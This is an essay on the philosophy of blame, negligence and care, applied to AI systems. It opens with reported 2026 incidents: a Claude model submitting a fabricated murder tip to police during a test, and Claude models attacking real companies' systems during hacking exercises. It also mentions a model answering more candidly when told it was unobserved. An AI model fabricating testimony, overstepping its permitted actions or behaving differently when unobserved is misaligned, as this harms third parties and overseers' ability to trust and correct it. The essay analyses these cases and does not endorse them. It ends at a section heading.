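# Whether AI systems can be blameworthy, negligent or caring

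## What does it mean to blame someone, and why ask it of AI?

To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame for something one did or failed to do. Philosophers have studied blameworthiness mainly in adult humans, with children, animals and people with severe mental illness as the difficult cases. AI systems are now another difficult case. Developers let language models browse websites, fill in forms and run programs, often without anyone approving each step. When such a system does damage by overlooking something it could have checked, people readily call it careless or say that it did not care. This may be a figure of speech, as when a driver calls an old car stubborn, or it may be literally true or false. Which it is depends on both what blame, negligence and care are and what goes on inside the system, and people disagree about both.

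### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. The incident became public on October 9 through Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended conduct, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have.

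The model was undergoing an automated test in which, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it had to generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but had not ruled out sending forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model came to a tip form. It wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The website contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

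The tip had very little effect because it was marked as spam and never reached the unit that would have vetted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, shut down the testing process responsible and alerted the police on October 7. The police department called the delay "unacceptable" and said its own safeguards did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

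The record of what the model did is fairly full, but why it did it is much less clear. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's tentative view that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Anthropic adds that this view may change. It explains most of the incidents in its report differently, as "persistence", meaning that a model unable to complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the tip poorly because nothing blocked the model. The instructions left it free to use forms, and the form worked.

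"Example content" is a better description, but an incomplete one. A person filling in a police form as an exercise would normally stop before submitting it, or first make sure that nobody would read it. Which of the words below could apply to the model depends on whether it registered, in any sense, that the form was live and that detectives might act on it, and if so, whether that had any influence on what it did next.

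### Harm, wrongdoing and blame

Causing harm, acting wrongly and being blameworthy are different things, though people often confuse them when something goes badly. A sober, attentive driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars has caused terrible harm but done nothing wrong. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial has, in one common sense, done the wrong thing, since the patient should not have had that drug, but hardly anyone would blame her. A poisoner whose victim never drinks the poison harms nobody but is plainly blameworthy.

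The philosopher J. L. Austin set out the standard distinction between justifications and excuses in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it.

The harm in the Philadelphia case was slight, largely because of luck. If the tip had got through, investigators might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. The act was also fairly clearly wrong. Inventing testimony about a murder and submitting it to the police violates almost any standard of conduct, and Anthropic itself lists the submission among things the model should not have done. None of this shows that the model is blameworthy, because it may have an excuse, or it may be the kind of thing that cannot be blamed and so needs no excuse.

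Excuses are traditionally divided into two kinds, which go back to Aristotle's discussion of force and ignorance in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and correspond to two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the conduct was up to the agent in the relevant way. Someone pushed into a stranger by a gust of wind doesn't meet this condition. The knowledge condition requires that the agent was aware of certain things, such as what it was doing, what might result and, on some versions, that the conduct was wrong. The nurse with the mislabelled vial doesn't meet the knowledge condition.

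Ignorance does not always excuse, however. A doctor who decided years ago to stop reading drug warnings may unknowingly prescribe a drug that has since been found dangerous. Philosophers often handle her case by tracing, which means explaining blame for an unwitting act by pointing to an earlier fault that the person committed knowingly. The next section takes up the long-running dispute over whether anyone can be blameworthy for failing to notice something when there is no such earlier fault.

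Control and knowledge are both hard to establish in the case of the false tip. No outside force made the model send the form, and a language model given the same page twice will often do different things, because its output usually involves some random selection. That variation doesn't show that the model had control, since a die can also land differently on a second throw and nobody thinks the die controls how it lands. It is also unclear whether the model knew the relevant facts. They were in its input, because the page concerned a homicide and carried a police form. But a system can process a fact without knowing it in the sense that matters for blame, just as a tired reader can look at a warning without taking it in.

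P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) changed how many philosophers understand these conditions. Strawson started from the feelings people have towards one another in ordinary dealings, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, and asked what they respond to. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I feel a particular kind of resentment only in the second case. I resent the attitude towards me that the act displays. Later writers call this quality of will, meaning how much an agent's conduct shows that it cares about what matters morally. Indifference is poor quality of will, just as malice is, which is why saying that someone does not care is an accusation.

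On this view, the two conditions matter because "I didn't know" and "I was pushed" are good excuses when they show that the act expressed no ill will or disregard. Strawson distinguished these from pleas about the agent as a whole, such as that he is only a child or that she is deeply deranged. Pleas of this second kind lead people to suspend resentment and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the agent as someone to manage, treat or train. Anthropic's practical response to the tip fit this attitude. The company stopped the process, added a validation step for future tests and said that it was modifying the model's training. These steps are sensible engineering whatever the model is, so they give little evidence about whether resentment would also have been fitting.

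### Three senses of responsibility

People who disagree about whether an agent is responsible sometimes mean different things by the word. Gary Watson, in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), distinguished attributability from accountability. An agent is responsible in the attributability sense when its conduct reveals something morally good or bad about it, such as generosity or cowardice. It is accountable when resentment, sanctions or demands for redress are fitting. David Shoemaker argued in 2011 for a further sense, answerability, in which the agent can be asked to give its reasons.

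A person can be responsible for something in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a man with marked psychopathic traits reasons well about how to get what he wants but cannot see another person's suffering as a reason for him to do anything. He talks an elderly neighbour out of her savings. That night he hears her crying through the wall and feels a flicker of pleasure. The fraud and the pleasure both reveal something ugly in him, so both are attributable to him. He can also answer for the fraud, since he can say why he chose her and why he thought the money worth the trouble. But he may have no reasons to give for the pleasure, which he did not choose to feel.

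A philosopher who agrees with Shoemaker can say that he is not accountable for either, if resentment is at bottom a demand for decent regard and he truly cannot grasp what others are demanding. That philosopher can still call him cruel and want him kept away from other people's savings. Courts do not generally reason this way and regularly punish psychopathic offenders. Angela Smith objected, in a 2012 reply to Shoemaker, that the three senses of responsibility are really one. In her view, even the flicker of pleasure reflects a judgment about how much the neighbour's misery matters, and it makes sense to ask him to defend that judgment.

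These distinctions let us ask about each kind of responsibility separately for an AI system. The false tip is attributable to Claude Haiku 4.5 only if it expresses something reasonably stable in the model and a quirk of a single prompt would not explain it just as well. To be answerable, the model must give reasons that bear some relation to what led it to produce the tip. Producing reasons on request is not enough, since any current chatbot does that fluently. Accountability requires still more, because the target of blame must be able to understand a demand and respond to it as a demand.

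The Philadelphia police's response fits this scheme. In a statement, they described the fabrication as the act of an AI system but told technology companies to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent such submissions, Fortune reports. One can agree that the companies owe redress and still wonder whether the act showed something bad about the model.

### Intention, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers and philosophers also grade wrongdoing by the state of mind behind it, mainly by what the agent knew. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute issued in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, has four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Three grades are enough for most moral discussion, with blameless ignorance below them. The table applies each to the Philadelphia form.

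| State of mind | What the agent knew | How the false tip would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | What the act would do, and it acted in order to do that | The model registered that police would read the tip and sent it to deceive them |
| Recklessness | That the act carried an unjustified risk | The model registered that the form might be live and sent it anyway to finish the task |
| Negligence | Nothing of the risk, though it should have noticed | The model never registered that anyone might read the tip, though the page gave ample sign of it |
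| Blameless ignorance | Nothing of the risk, and it could not reasonably have noticed | The model had no usable sign that the page was real |

The visible conduct in every row is the same few sentences and submitted form. The last row looks the least likely, given what was on the page, and Anthropic's tentative reading counts against the first. That leaves recklessness and negligence, which differ only in whether the AI noticed the risk.

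AI developers use the word "recklessness" more loosely. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The company found recklessness, which it described as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A system could show that pattern of behaviour without being aware of any risk.

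One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. The model almost never questioned this assumption. Anthropic calls this reckless. Under the stricter definition of recklessness, which requires the agent to know of the risk, it is closer to negligence, at least if it never occurred to the model that it might lack permission. There is some evidence for this, since the model went ahead much less often when researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

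### Care and due care

The word "careless" can mislead here because it can describe either an attitude or a performance. Care as an attitude is a lasting concern for something for its own sake. Theories differ on whether it is a matter of desire, emotional disposition or judgment, and a later section compares them. Performance is judged against due care, which is the precaution a standard requires of an agent in its situation, whatever the agent feels.

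An agent can care about someone without taking due care, and can take due care without caring about the person. A devoted father, worn out after three nights with a sick daughter, gives her a second dose of medicine without checking the chart where her mother recorded the first. He has failed to take due care, even though he loves her. A pharmacist who despises his customers may check every label twice because he is afraid of losing his licence. He takes due care, even though he would not mind much if they were ill.

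Observers can often judge due care from the outside. For the false tip, due care would have meant something like checking whether the form was live and not sending it if in doubt. The model sent it, which we can establish without any theory of what machines feel. Concluding that "it did not care about the victim's family" is a further step, and the father's case shows why that step is unsafe even with humans. The pharmacist's case shows the opposite danger, which is inferring concern from careful behavior. A developer could train a model to check everything twice, and the checking might come from concern for the people affected, from reward-seeking (acting to score well with whatever grades the system rather than for the sake of the task), or from nothing that deserves to be called a motive.

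### How a language model comes to act, and why its words are weak evidence

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer processes an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusts the function's internal numbers to make the actual next piece of text more probable. Further training shapes the result into an assistant. For the model in the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the aim of this stage as making the assistant helpful, honest and harmless, and lists reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback among the methods. Roughly, people or other models grade the outputs, and the training procedure makes highly graded kinds of output more likely.

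Developers turn the model into an AI agent by running it in a loop with software tools, which is how Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes "agentic" tasks. An ordinary program gives the model its instructions and, for instance, the text of a webpage. The model produces more text, which may include a command to fill in a field or press a button. The model's part in sending the tip was to produce text of this kind. The program carries out the command, feeds back the result, and repeats the cycle until the task ends.

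This history gives reason to doubt that the text reports a motive. People write things like "I recall seeing someone" in tip forms, so a system that has learned from human writing will tend to do the same, whether or not anything in the system corresponds to recalling. The same applies to a later apology or explanation, and graders may also have favoured explanations that sounded good.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it investigated the hacking incidents. In July 2026 it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It based this on Claude's repeated references to a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's statements. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers edited the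 record of its run to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned later, it was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

These were different models from Claude Haiku 4.5, in a very different kind of test, so they cannot show why it sent the tip. A model's words can still be evidence, though. Another model in the same set of incidents stopped its attack immediately after writing that its simulation theory was false, although it kept attacking in most reruns from points in that episode. If Claude Haiku 4.5 were to explain now that it had only been making up an example, that would be some evidence that it had. The evidence would be much stronger if the model also left the form unsent whenever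 the page stated plainly that detectives read every tip.

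## Can anyone be blameworthy for what they failed to notice?

People often refuse to accept "I didn't notice" as an excuse. If a driver reverses over a bicycle because he wasn't looking, the owner will probably still blame him. Yet most people think that blame requires control, and it is hard to see what control someone has over a danger that never crosses his mind. Samuel Murray's *Responsibility and Vigilance* describes how some philosophers respond by no longer treating control as necessary for responsibility, while others deny that people like the driver are responsible.

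### The argument from unawareness

Matt King's *The Problem with Negligence* (2009) describes a tired driver, Nate, who backs out of his driveway while thinking about the day's meetings and half listening to a radio commercial. He doesn't see a child walking to school and hits him, breaking the child's leg. Nate didn't want to hurt anyone, and the danger didn't occur to him, though it should have. This makes him negligent rather than reckless, because a reckless driver is aware of the risk and takes it anyway.

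The argument that Nate is not to blame runs as follows:

1. A person is blameworthy for a harm only if he had control over whether he caused it.
2. A person has that control only if he is aware that he might cause the harm.
3. A negligent person is not aware of this.
4. So a negligent person is not blameworthy for the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to blame Nate must reject or qualify one of them. Sceptics about negligence accept all the premises and conclude that Nate is not blameworthy. Defenders of tracing agree that blame requires control and that control requires awareness, but add that earlier control and awareness may be enough. Quality-of-will theorists deny that blame requires control, because they think it is enough that a person's conduct shows how little they care. Capacity theorists deny that control requires awareness, because a person can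 fail to notice a danger they were able to notice. Almost everyone accepts that the negligent person is unaware of the risk, though there is some dispute about what counts as being unaware.

### The case for letting Nate off

The argument relies on volitionism, the view that all blame must rest on a choice the agent knew to be wrong. This view fits the clearest cases well. When someone stabs a rival, he is responsible partly because he meant to do it and knew he was doing it. "I didn't mean to" and "I didn't know" are among the most common excuses, and they work by denying that the person intended the result or knew he was causing it.

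In a 1986 paper, Michael Zimmerman defended the step from control to awareness with the example of Sam, a shopper. Sam walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer will be its millionth and will win a big prize. He could have gone in, so he had what Zimmerman calls standard control over winning. But it would be unfair of his wife to berate him for not winning. Zimmerman argues that this is because Sam lacked enhanced control, which requires knowing that one has the opportunity. If Sam's ignorance of the prize excuses him, Nate's ignorance of the child seems to excuse Nate too.

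Gideon Rosen argues that it is unfair to sanction people for doing what they blamelessly believe is permissible, because we could not reasonably expect them to do otherwise. His example is a Hittite lord in the ancient Near East who buys and sells slaves. Nobody around him has ever objected to slavery on moral grounds, and it would take a moral genius to see that it is wrong. The lord acts terribly, but Rosen thinks he is not to blame.

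Rosen's reasoning leads to a regress. Wrongdoing in ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance is, and the ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from some earlier fault. If the person committed that fault in ignorance too, we have to look further back. The search can end only at an act that the person knew to be wrong when he did it. We can rarely identify such an act with any confidence, so Rosen concludes that we are rarely justified in blaming people for what they do in ignorance. Randolph Clarke points out in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* that the sceptics do not all go equally far. Neil Levy denies moral responsibility altogether and Rosen is sceptical about it in general, while Zimmerman holds neither view.

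King relies more on comparison than on principle. Lenny is watching a film at a crowded party where some of the guests are lying on the floor. He gets up for a soda, still distracted by the film, and steps on a friend's hand. King thinks Lenny's inadvertence excuses him, and Nate was inadvertent in the same way. Both men should have looked, and both broke a general duty to take care. Nate did much more harm, but King argues that the size of a harm affects only how blameworthy a responsible person is, not whether he is responsible. On King's view, Nate's responsibility would be the same if he had run over a rosebush instead of the child.

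King can still explain why we are harder on Nate. Careless driving has a much higher expected harm than careless walking, because the possible harm is worse, more likely, or both. Someone who fires a gun carelessly in Manhattan is negligent, whereas someone who does so in the middle of Montana may be merely inadvertent, because he is so unlikely to hit anyone. On this account, "negligence" means inattention that risks too much. We have good reason to shout at negligent people, if only to make them more careful, but they are no more responsible for the results than Lenny is.

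The comparison depends on the claim that Lenny has a full excuse, which is doubtful. Most people in his position would apologise, and "sorry, I wasn't looking" sounds more like an admission than a defence. Perhaps Lenny is slightly blameworthy for a slight harm and Nate is more blameworthy for a serious one. King replies that nobody earns praise for doing good inadvertently, however great the good. He adds that anyone who blames both men still has to explain how they can be responsible without the conscious element of ordinary wrongdoing. The other views in this debate all try to explain this.

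### Tracing blame to an earlier fault

The least radical reply is tracing, illustrated earlier by the doctor who stopped reading drug warnings. Sven, another of King's characters, gets so drunk that he hardly knows what he is doing, then drives home and injures four people in a family car. He may have lacked the relevant awareness when he crashed, but he lacked it because he had chosen to drink. King accepts that tracing can explain Sven's responsibility.

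Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) is the classic discussion. It concerns people who do wrong without realising it because of an earlier fault, which Smith calls a benighting act, in which they damaged their own knowledge or passed up a chance to improve it. Smith argues that blame carries over to the later act only if the person actually foresaw the risk of such wrongdoing at the earlier time. Andrew Ingram's *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy* gives an example that meets this condition. A climber notices that her rope is dangerously weak but leaves it in her bag. A week later, no longer thinking about its condition, she uses it to hoist a friend, who dies when it snaps.

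Nate's history need not contain anything like this. He did not choose to think about his meetings, since such thoughts often just come to mind. He turned on the radio, but he did not choose to let it distract him. He may have slept well, got up in good time and still not realised that he was groggy. If these details seem to suggest some earlier carelessness, King invites us to remove them and suppose instead that a bird caught Nate's eye. Nate is still negligent, but his negligence can no longer be traced to anything earlier.

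In *Minding Negligence*, Craig Agule argues that tracing also fails when there is an earlier moment to trace blame to. In 2008 Jeri Dawn Montgomery was talking on her phone while driving near Houston, Texas. She realised too late that she was passing the highway entrance, swerved towards it and cut off a pickup truck. A passenger in a third vehicle died in the collision that followed, and a court convicted Montgomery of criminally negligent homicide. We might trace her fault to the start of the drive, when she could have put the phone in the glovebox. If she knew then that it would distract her dangerously, her real fault was recklessness. If she did not know, leaving the phone within reach was itself negligent, and we still have to explain why she is to blame for that.

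In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray defends tracing, arguing that theories that base responsibility on control require it to account for certain kinds of negligence. This is compatible with Agule's criticism. If control theories require tracing and tracing often fails, then either much negligence is blameless or blame does not depend on this kind of control.

### FitzPatrick's four kinds of negligence

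The question may be hard partly because "negligence" covers very different failings. In a 2021 chapter, William FitzPatrick distinguishes four kinds and does not judge them all the same way.

| Kind of negligence | Example | Is the person blameworthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial awareness of a long-term risk | A parent keeps putting off installing a fire alarm | Yes |
| Thoughtlessness | A driver knows he should check his mirror and look over his shoulder, but thinks the risk is low and doesn't bother | Yes |
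| Ignorance or false belief | Parents don't know that soft pillows and thick bedding are dangerous in a baby's crib | Yes, because warnings about this are everywhere |
| Ignorance or false belief | Parents don't realise at once that their baby has a rare and severe illness | No, because they could not reasonably have known |
| Failure of mental equipment | Someone's memory lets her down, though she has not been lazy or careless | No |

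FitzPatrick asks in each case whether we could reasonably have expected the person to do better. A sceptic can accept the verdicts on the fire alarm and the mirror, because the parent and the driver both have some awareness of the risk. The parent has a general idea that houses burn down and the driver knows what he is skipping, so their cases come close to recklessness.

The crib case is harder for the sceptic because these parents do not know of the danger and may never have knowingly passed up a chance to learn about it. In 2008, FitzPatrick argued against Rosen that people can be responsible for ignorance that comes from vices such as laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity. This view goes beyond volitionism, since lazy and incurious people don't usually think they are doing wrong at the time.

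Memory lapses are a different case. In FitzPatrick's view, when a person forgets in this way, processes that she relies on to act have failed, but these processes are not themselves things she does. We cannot reasonably expect people never to have such failures, so she is not to blame. This is the conclusion that capacity theorists most want to refute.

If the kinds differ this much, it may be a mistake to look for one explanation of blame that fits them all. Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd, in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*, list five standard explanations, including an unused capacity to notice the risk, a defect of character and the deliberate breaking of a rule about known precautions. Some of these may well suit the driver who skips the mirror, and others the parents with the crib.

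### Noticing and caring

Quality-of-will theorists, who build on Strawson, think it is a mistake to look for an earlier choice, because conduct can show a lack of concern for others whether or not the person chose it. What we notice without trying depends partly on what matters to us, which is why a man who loves his dog sees that it is limping before anyone else does.

Angela Smith gives the example of a husband who routinely fails to consider his wife's interests. Her wishes don't come to mind when he makes plans, though he never decides to ignore them. His unawareness would be an odd excuse, because it is exactly what she has reason to resent.

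Ingram applies this approach to criminal negligence, using Nomy Arpaly's account of moral concern as responsiveness to moral reasons. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder later built a full definition of blameworthiness on related ideas. The approach also excuses some failures. Suppose Jane promised to return a borrowed book within a month and has not done so after two, because she is severely depressed. She may care about her promise as much as anyone, but her illness keeps her from acting on that concern. Her failure therefore does not show a lack of concern, and she is not to blame for it.

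In his 2009 paper King objected that one lapse tells us very little about what a person cares about. The husband's neglect forms a pattern, but Nate may have been a model driver until that morning. He may even be fond of the child, a neighbour's son who mows his lawn and shovels his snow. King thinks that stipulating that failing to pay attention is itself a form of ill will only assumes the conclusion. It would also make Nate's ill will different in kind from that of a man who punches a bartender, because that man's hostility exists before the punch and helps to cause it.

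Quality-of-will theorists can accept much of this. A single lapse may result from indifference even if it is poor evidence of it. But if Nate cared about the child as much as he should have, and indifference played no part in his lapse, on their view he is not to blame, even though he was negligent.

### Risks that registered and risks that did not

King himself later defended an account of this type in *The Boundaries of Negligence* (2021). He now treats negligence as fundamentally a failure of motivation. The negligent person does not care enough about some moral aim, and whether he foresees the harm is incidental.

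On King's account, caring about other people's interests partly involves giving them the right priority and responding accordingly. King draws on psychology to argue that we set many of these priorities unconsciously. When someone concentrates on a task, one attention system keeps his mind on it and suppresses other stimuli. A second system monitors his surroundings, uses memory to assess whether anything there is relevant, and can bring anything relevant to his conscious attention. So a person's mind can take in and evaluate information before he is aware of it, or without his ever becoming aware of it.

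On King's account, a person may be unaware of a risk for two reasons. Sometimes the risk never registers, perhaps because the person happened not to look in the right direction. King calls this pure inadvertence, and it is not culpable. In other cases the information reaches the person's mind, but his mind suppresses it in favour of what he is already doing. King thinks this shows that the person gave the risk too low a priority, and so did not care enough about the people it threatened. This is culpable negligence, even though he was never conscious of the risk.

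Suppose something small moves in Nate's mirror, and his mind registers it but screens it out so that he can keep thinking about his meetings. He is then culpable on King's later account. If he never looked in the mirror and nothing else hinted at the child's presence, he seems blameless. That is awkward, because the driver who doesn't look is the one we would most like to blame. King could reply that experienced drivers know they should look behind them, and that Nate's mind suppressed this knowledge too. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether it did. King admits that such cases are hard to tell apart, and answers that it is just as hard to know what conscious wrongdoers are thinking.

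A more basic objection is that King's account turns negligence into wilful blindness. A wilfully blind person suspects something and chooses not to find out, like someone who accepts a gift that looks stolen and takes care not to ask where it came from. King's negligent person seems to do the same thing unconsciously, by shutting out the warning. Yet we normally think wilful blindness is worse than negligence. King could reply that it is worse because the person consciously avoids finding out. That is sensible, but it restores some of the importance of awareness that King set out to deny.

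What a person suppresses also may not always reveal what they care about. A devoted mother, for example, might be unable to admit to herself that her daughter has anorexia because she believes that good mothers do not raise children with eating disorders. She might therefore fail to take the girl to a doctor. She may well have registered the signs and suppressed them, but her commitment to being a good mother made them unbearable. It would be a mistake to conclude that she doesn't care enough about her daughter.

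Gideon Yaffe has a different explanation of why we blame negligent people less than reckless ones. We want other people not even to consider some wrongs. We do not want a friend who weighs up whether to betray us, and a driver who deliberates about whether to stop at a stop sign is dangerous. According to Yaffe, the negligent person has too much of this useful kind of obliviousness, whereas the reckless person sees the risk and takes it anyway. But Yaffe seems to conflate not considering doing wrong with not noticing a risk, since a person who would never consider hurting a child may still be very good at noticing children behind his car.

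### Slips and unused capacities

In *Negligence*, Santiago Amaya shows how much can depend on details that a short example leaves out. Randy's wife asks him to pick up groceries on his way home for a party that evening. He plans to stop at the store but gets absorbed in thoughts about work and drives straight home. By the time he realises, the store is closed.

In one version of the story, the party didn't come to mind as Randy passed the store because it was low on his list of priorities. A quality-of-will theorist can then say that his forgetting shows how little he cared. In the other version, he cared about the party as much as anyone would, but fell into his usual routine once he was on the familiar road. Amaya calls this second kind of lapse a slip. Randy never changed his mind about stopping, but his intention failed to guide what he did. Amaya says it is a bad inference to conclude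 from this that he didn't care.

Amaya also separates mistakes of competence from mistakes of performance, a distinction borrowed from linguistics. The two differ in what would have corrected the mistake. A cook who doesn't know that peanut oil is dangerous for a friend with a peanut allergy needs new information, while a cook who knows this but has forgotten about the friend's allergy needs only a reminder. Slips are mistakes of performance. It seems fairer to blame people for these than for mistakes of competence, because they already accept the standard they missed and know how to meet it.

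Clarke builds a theory of blame for such cases. In his main example, which is much like Randy's, Clarke promised his wife that he would buy milk on the way home, but he began thinking about a paper he was writing and drove past the store. He had done nothing wrong earlier, because he rarely forgets such things and could reasonably trust his memory. Setting an alarm on his phone would have been almost compulsive. Nor does he care too little about his wife's interests. Clarke still thinks she would be right to blame him a little.

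According to Clarke, a morally responsible person is blameworthy for an omission she is unaware of if two conditions hold. First, she is free in failing to act, meaning that she has the ability and opportunity to act and nothing like a stroke or a fit of madness prevents her. Second, her unawareness falls below a cognitive standard that applies to her, given her abilities and situation. When Clarke forgot the milk, he could easily have remembered it, and no car crash or shocking news had driven it from his mind, so he meets both conditions.

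Clarke can use this theory to answer the sceptics' examples. Sam had no way of knowing about the prize, so his ignorance was not substandard. That is enough to explain why he has an excuse, without Zimmerman's stronger principle that blame always requires awareness. Suppose instead that Sam had read in that morning's paper that a mannequin in the window would raise its hand when the prize was about to be won. He saw the raised hand but forgot the article and walked on. His wife now has more reason to complain, although he is just as unaware of his opportunity. The Hittite lord is still excused, since Clarke agrees that it would have taken a moral genius to do better.

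Clarke also finds an ambiguity in Rosen's appeal to what we can reasonably expect. "Expect" can mean predict, and we cannot predict that people will avoid what they think is permissible. It can also mean hold to a standard, and moral standards still apply to someone who innocently believes he is meeting them.

Clarke goes further and questions whether a person must be to blame for his ignorance to be blameworthy for what he does because of it. Bob collects his daughter from school every day and parks where the buses need to pass from three o'clock. He usually leaves within minutes. One day an administrator wrongly insists that the girl has misbehaved badly, Bob spends half an hour sorting it out, and the buses cannot get past his car. He had no obligation to set a timer, so he may not be to blame for forgetting the car. Clarke thinks Bob is still to blame for the delay, but admits that his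 own verdicts on such cases are open to dispute.

### Is an unused ability enough?

Clarke's later chapter *Accounting for Failure* extends the same view from minor lapses to fatal ones. Ann is driving an unfamiliar route when she suddenly solves a work problem. Distracted, she misses a stop sign and kills a passenger in another car. In another case, a loving father means to take his baby to a new child-care centre but drives to work out of habit. He leaves her in the car on a scorching morning, and she dies. Clarke holds that both are morally blameworthy, although neither shows ill will or indifference, because they failed at things that were easy for them and so wronged someone.

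According to Amaya, about 30 toddlers in the United States die as the baby did each summer. People respond with anything from fury to pity. Some parents never face charges, while others have received sentences ranging from a year's probation to 15 years in prison. Everyday moral practice therefore gives at most uneven support for blame in these cases.

Some philosophers would call the father's lapse a glitch in his memory, something that happened to him and was not his fault. Clarke replies that we take credit when our memory and judgment serve us well, so we cannot disown them when they fail. But his theory does excuse some glitches, such as when an attentive, well-meaning person drops a vase. In his view, the father failed to carry out his own intention, which is a fault of the will, while the person who drops the vase only performs an action badly. FitzPatrick and Clarke disagree about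 whether a lapse of memory is a fault of the will.

Alexander Greenberg's *‘But What Does that Say About Me?’* raises the worry more generally, as an objection to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart held that we may punish people for negligence if they had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law required and a fair opportunity to use them. Greenberg objects that failing to use a capacity does not always reflect badly on a person, and that blame requires something that does. He therefore combines the two approaches. To be blameworthy, a negligent person must have had the capacity to do better, and her failure to use it must show ill will or too little good will. On this view, a father who cared as much as he should have but still slipped up is not blameworthy.

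Agule ties blame to control but denies that control depends on awareness. He relies on a theory that explains agency by the brain's executive functions, which include planning, attention, working memory and monitoring one's own behaviour. Montgomery plausibly believed that phoning while driving was dangerous and that she was phoning while driving, but she never connected the two beliefs. On Agule's account, her executive functions were dealing with the features that made her driving risky, even though she didn't appreciate the risk. He concludes that she was exercising control, and that her mental state was something real and not just the absence of a thought she should have had. He also considers her less culpable than if she had been reckless, because less of her agency was engaged.

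Sceptics can also resist Clarke by explaining why we mistakenly blame people like the father. Matthew Talbert suggests that we are so alert to signs of disrespect that we see it where there is none. Clarke reports three studies, published by Samuel Murray and colleagues in 2019, that count against this. Participants read about a man who forgot to do something he had promised. Even when the story made clear that he cared a great deal about it, they generally rated his fault and blameworthiness well above the middle of a seven-point scale. How much he cared had only small effects on these judgments in the first two studies and no significant effect in the third. Participants also correctly identified how much he had cared, so they were not imagining indifference.

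These results show how people blame, but people may be wrong to blame as they do. The results are consistent with Levy's explanation, which is that blame evolved to pick out those who deliberately cheat on cooperation, and that the urge to blame can persist even when we know that someone meant well. Amaya points to another source of error, hindsight bias, which leads people to judge an event more foreseeable once they know it happened. Every judgment that Nate or the father "should have noticed" comes after the injury, so we probably overestimate how obvious the danger was. That is a reason to be cautious about particular verdicts, but it does not show that all of them are mistaken.

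*Moral Responsibility and Negligence* (2025), a paper in *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, assumes that we can be responsible for negligence and examines which principles theories of responsibility would have to give up as a result. One is that responsibility requires control. Another is the Actual Sequence Thesis, that only the events that actually led to an outcome determine whether someone is responsible for it. Harry Frankfurt's work in 1969 made this thesis attractive. Suppose a man commits a crime for his own reasons, unaware that someone is standing by to force him if he hesitates. He could not have avoided the crime, but he seems fully responsible because the other person never intervenes.

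Negligence seems to work differently. Suppose two drivers each reverse without thinking about what is behind them. One could have noticed the child there, but the other could not, because of an undiagnosed brain condition. Both lack the same thought, and the difference between them appears to be that only the first could have noticed the child. A defender of the thesis might answer that the brain condition is itself part of what actually happened. The paper concludes that responsibility at least sometimes rests on the ability to do otherwise. But it assumes that negligent people can be responsible, and a sceptic can reverse the argument. Anyone who is more confident that blame requires control than that Nate deserves blame will take the same conflict as a reason to stop blaming Nate.

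## How do consequentialist and other ethical theories judge poor attention?

Philosophers who disagree about whether Nate or the forgetful father deserves blame disagree about what blame requires. Moral theories also differ on what, if anything, an inattentive person has done wrong. Applying them all to a single case makes them easier to compare.

Ruth is a nurse on a ward that stocks one drug in two strengths, in vials that look much alike. She glances at a label, takes the stronger vial and gives a patient ten times the dose his doctor ordered. In one version, she was reading a message on her phone. In the other, she was hurrying because forty patients were waiting for their medicine. In both, the label was accurate and a second look would have shown her the mistake, but it never occurred to her that she might have the wrong vial. Most people would judge her more harshly in the version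 where she was reading her phone.

Consequentialists judge things by how good or bad their results are. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure results by the happiness or well-being of everyone affected. Consequentialists need to ask separately whether giving the dose was wrong, whether Ruth's habits of attention are good ones to have, and whether blaming her would do any good. These questions can have different answers, and some familiar objections to consequentialism depend on treating them as a single question.

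### Was giving the dose wrong?

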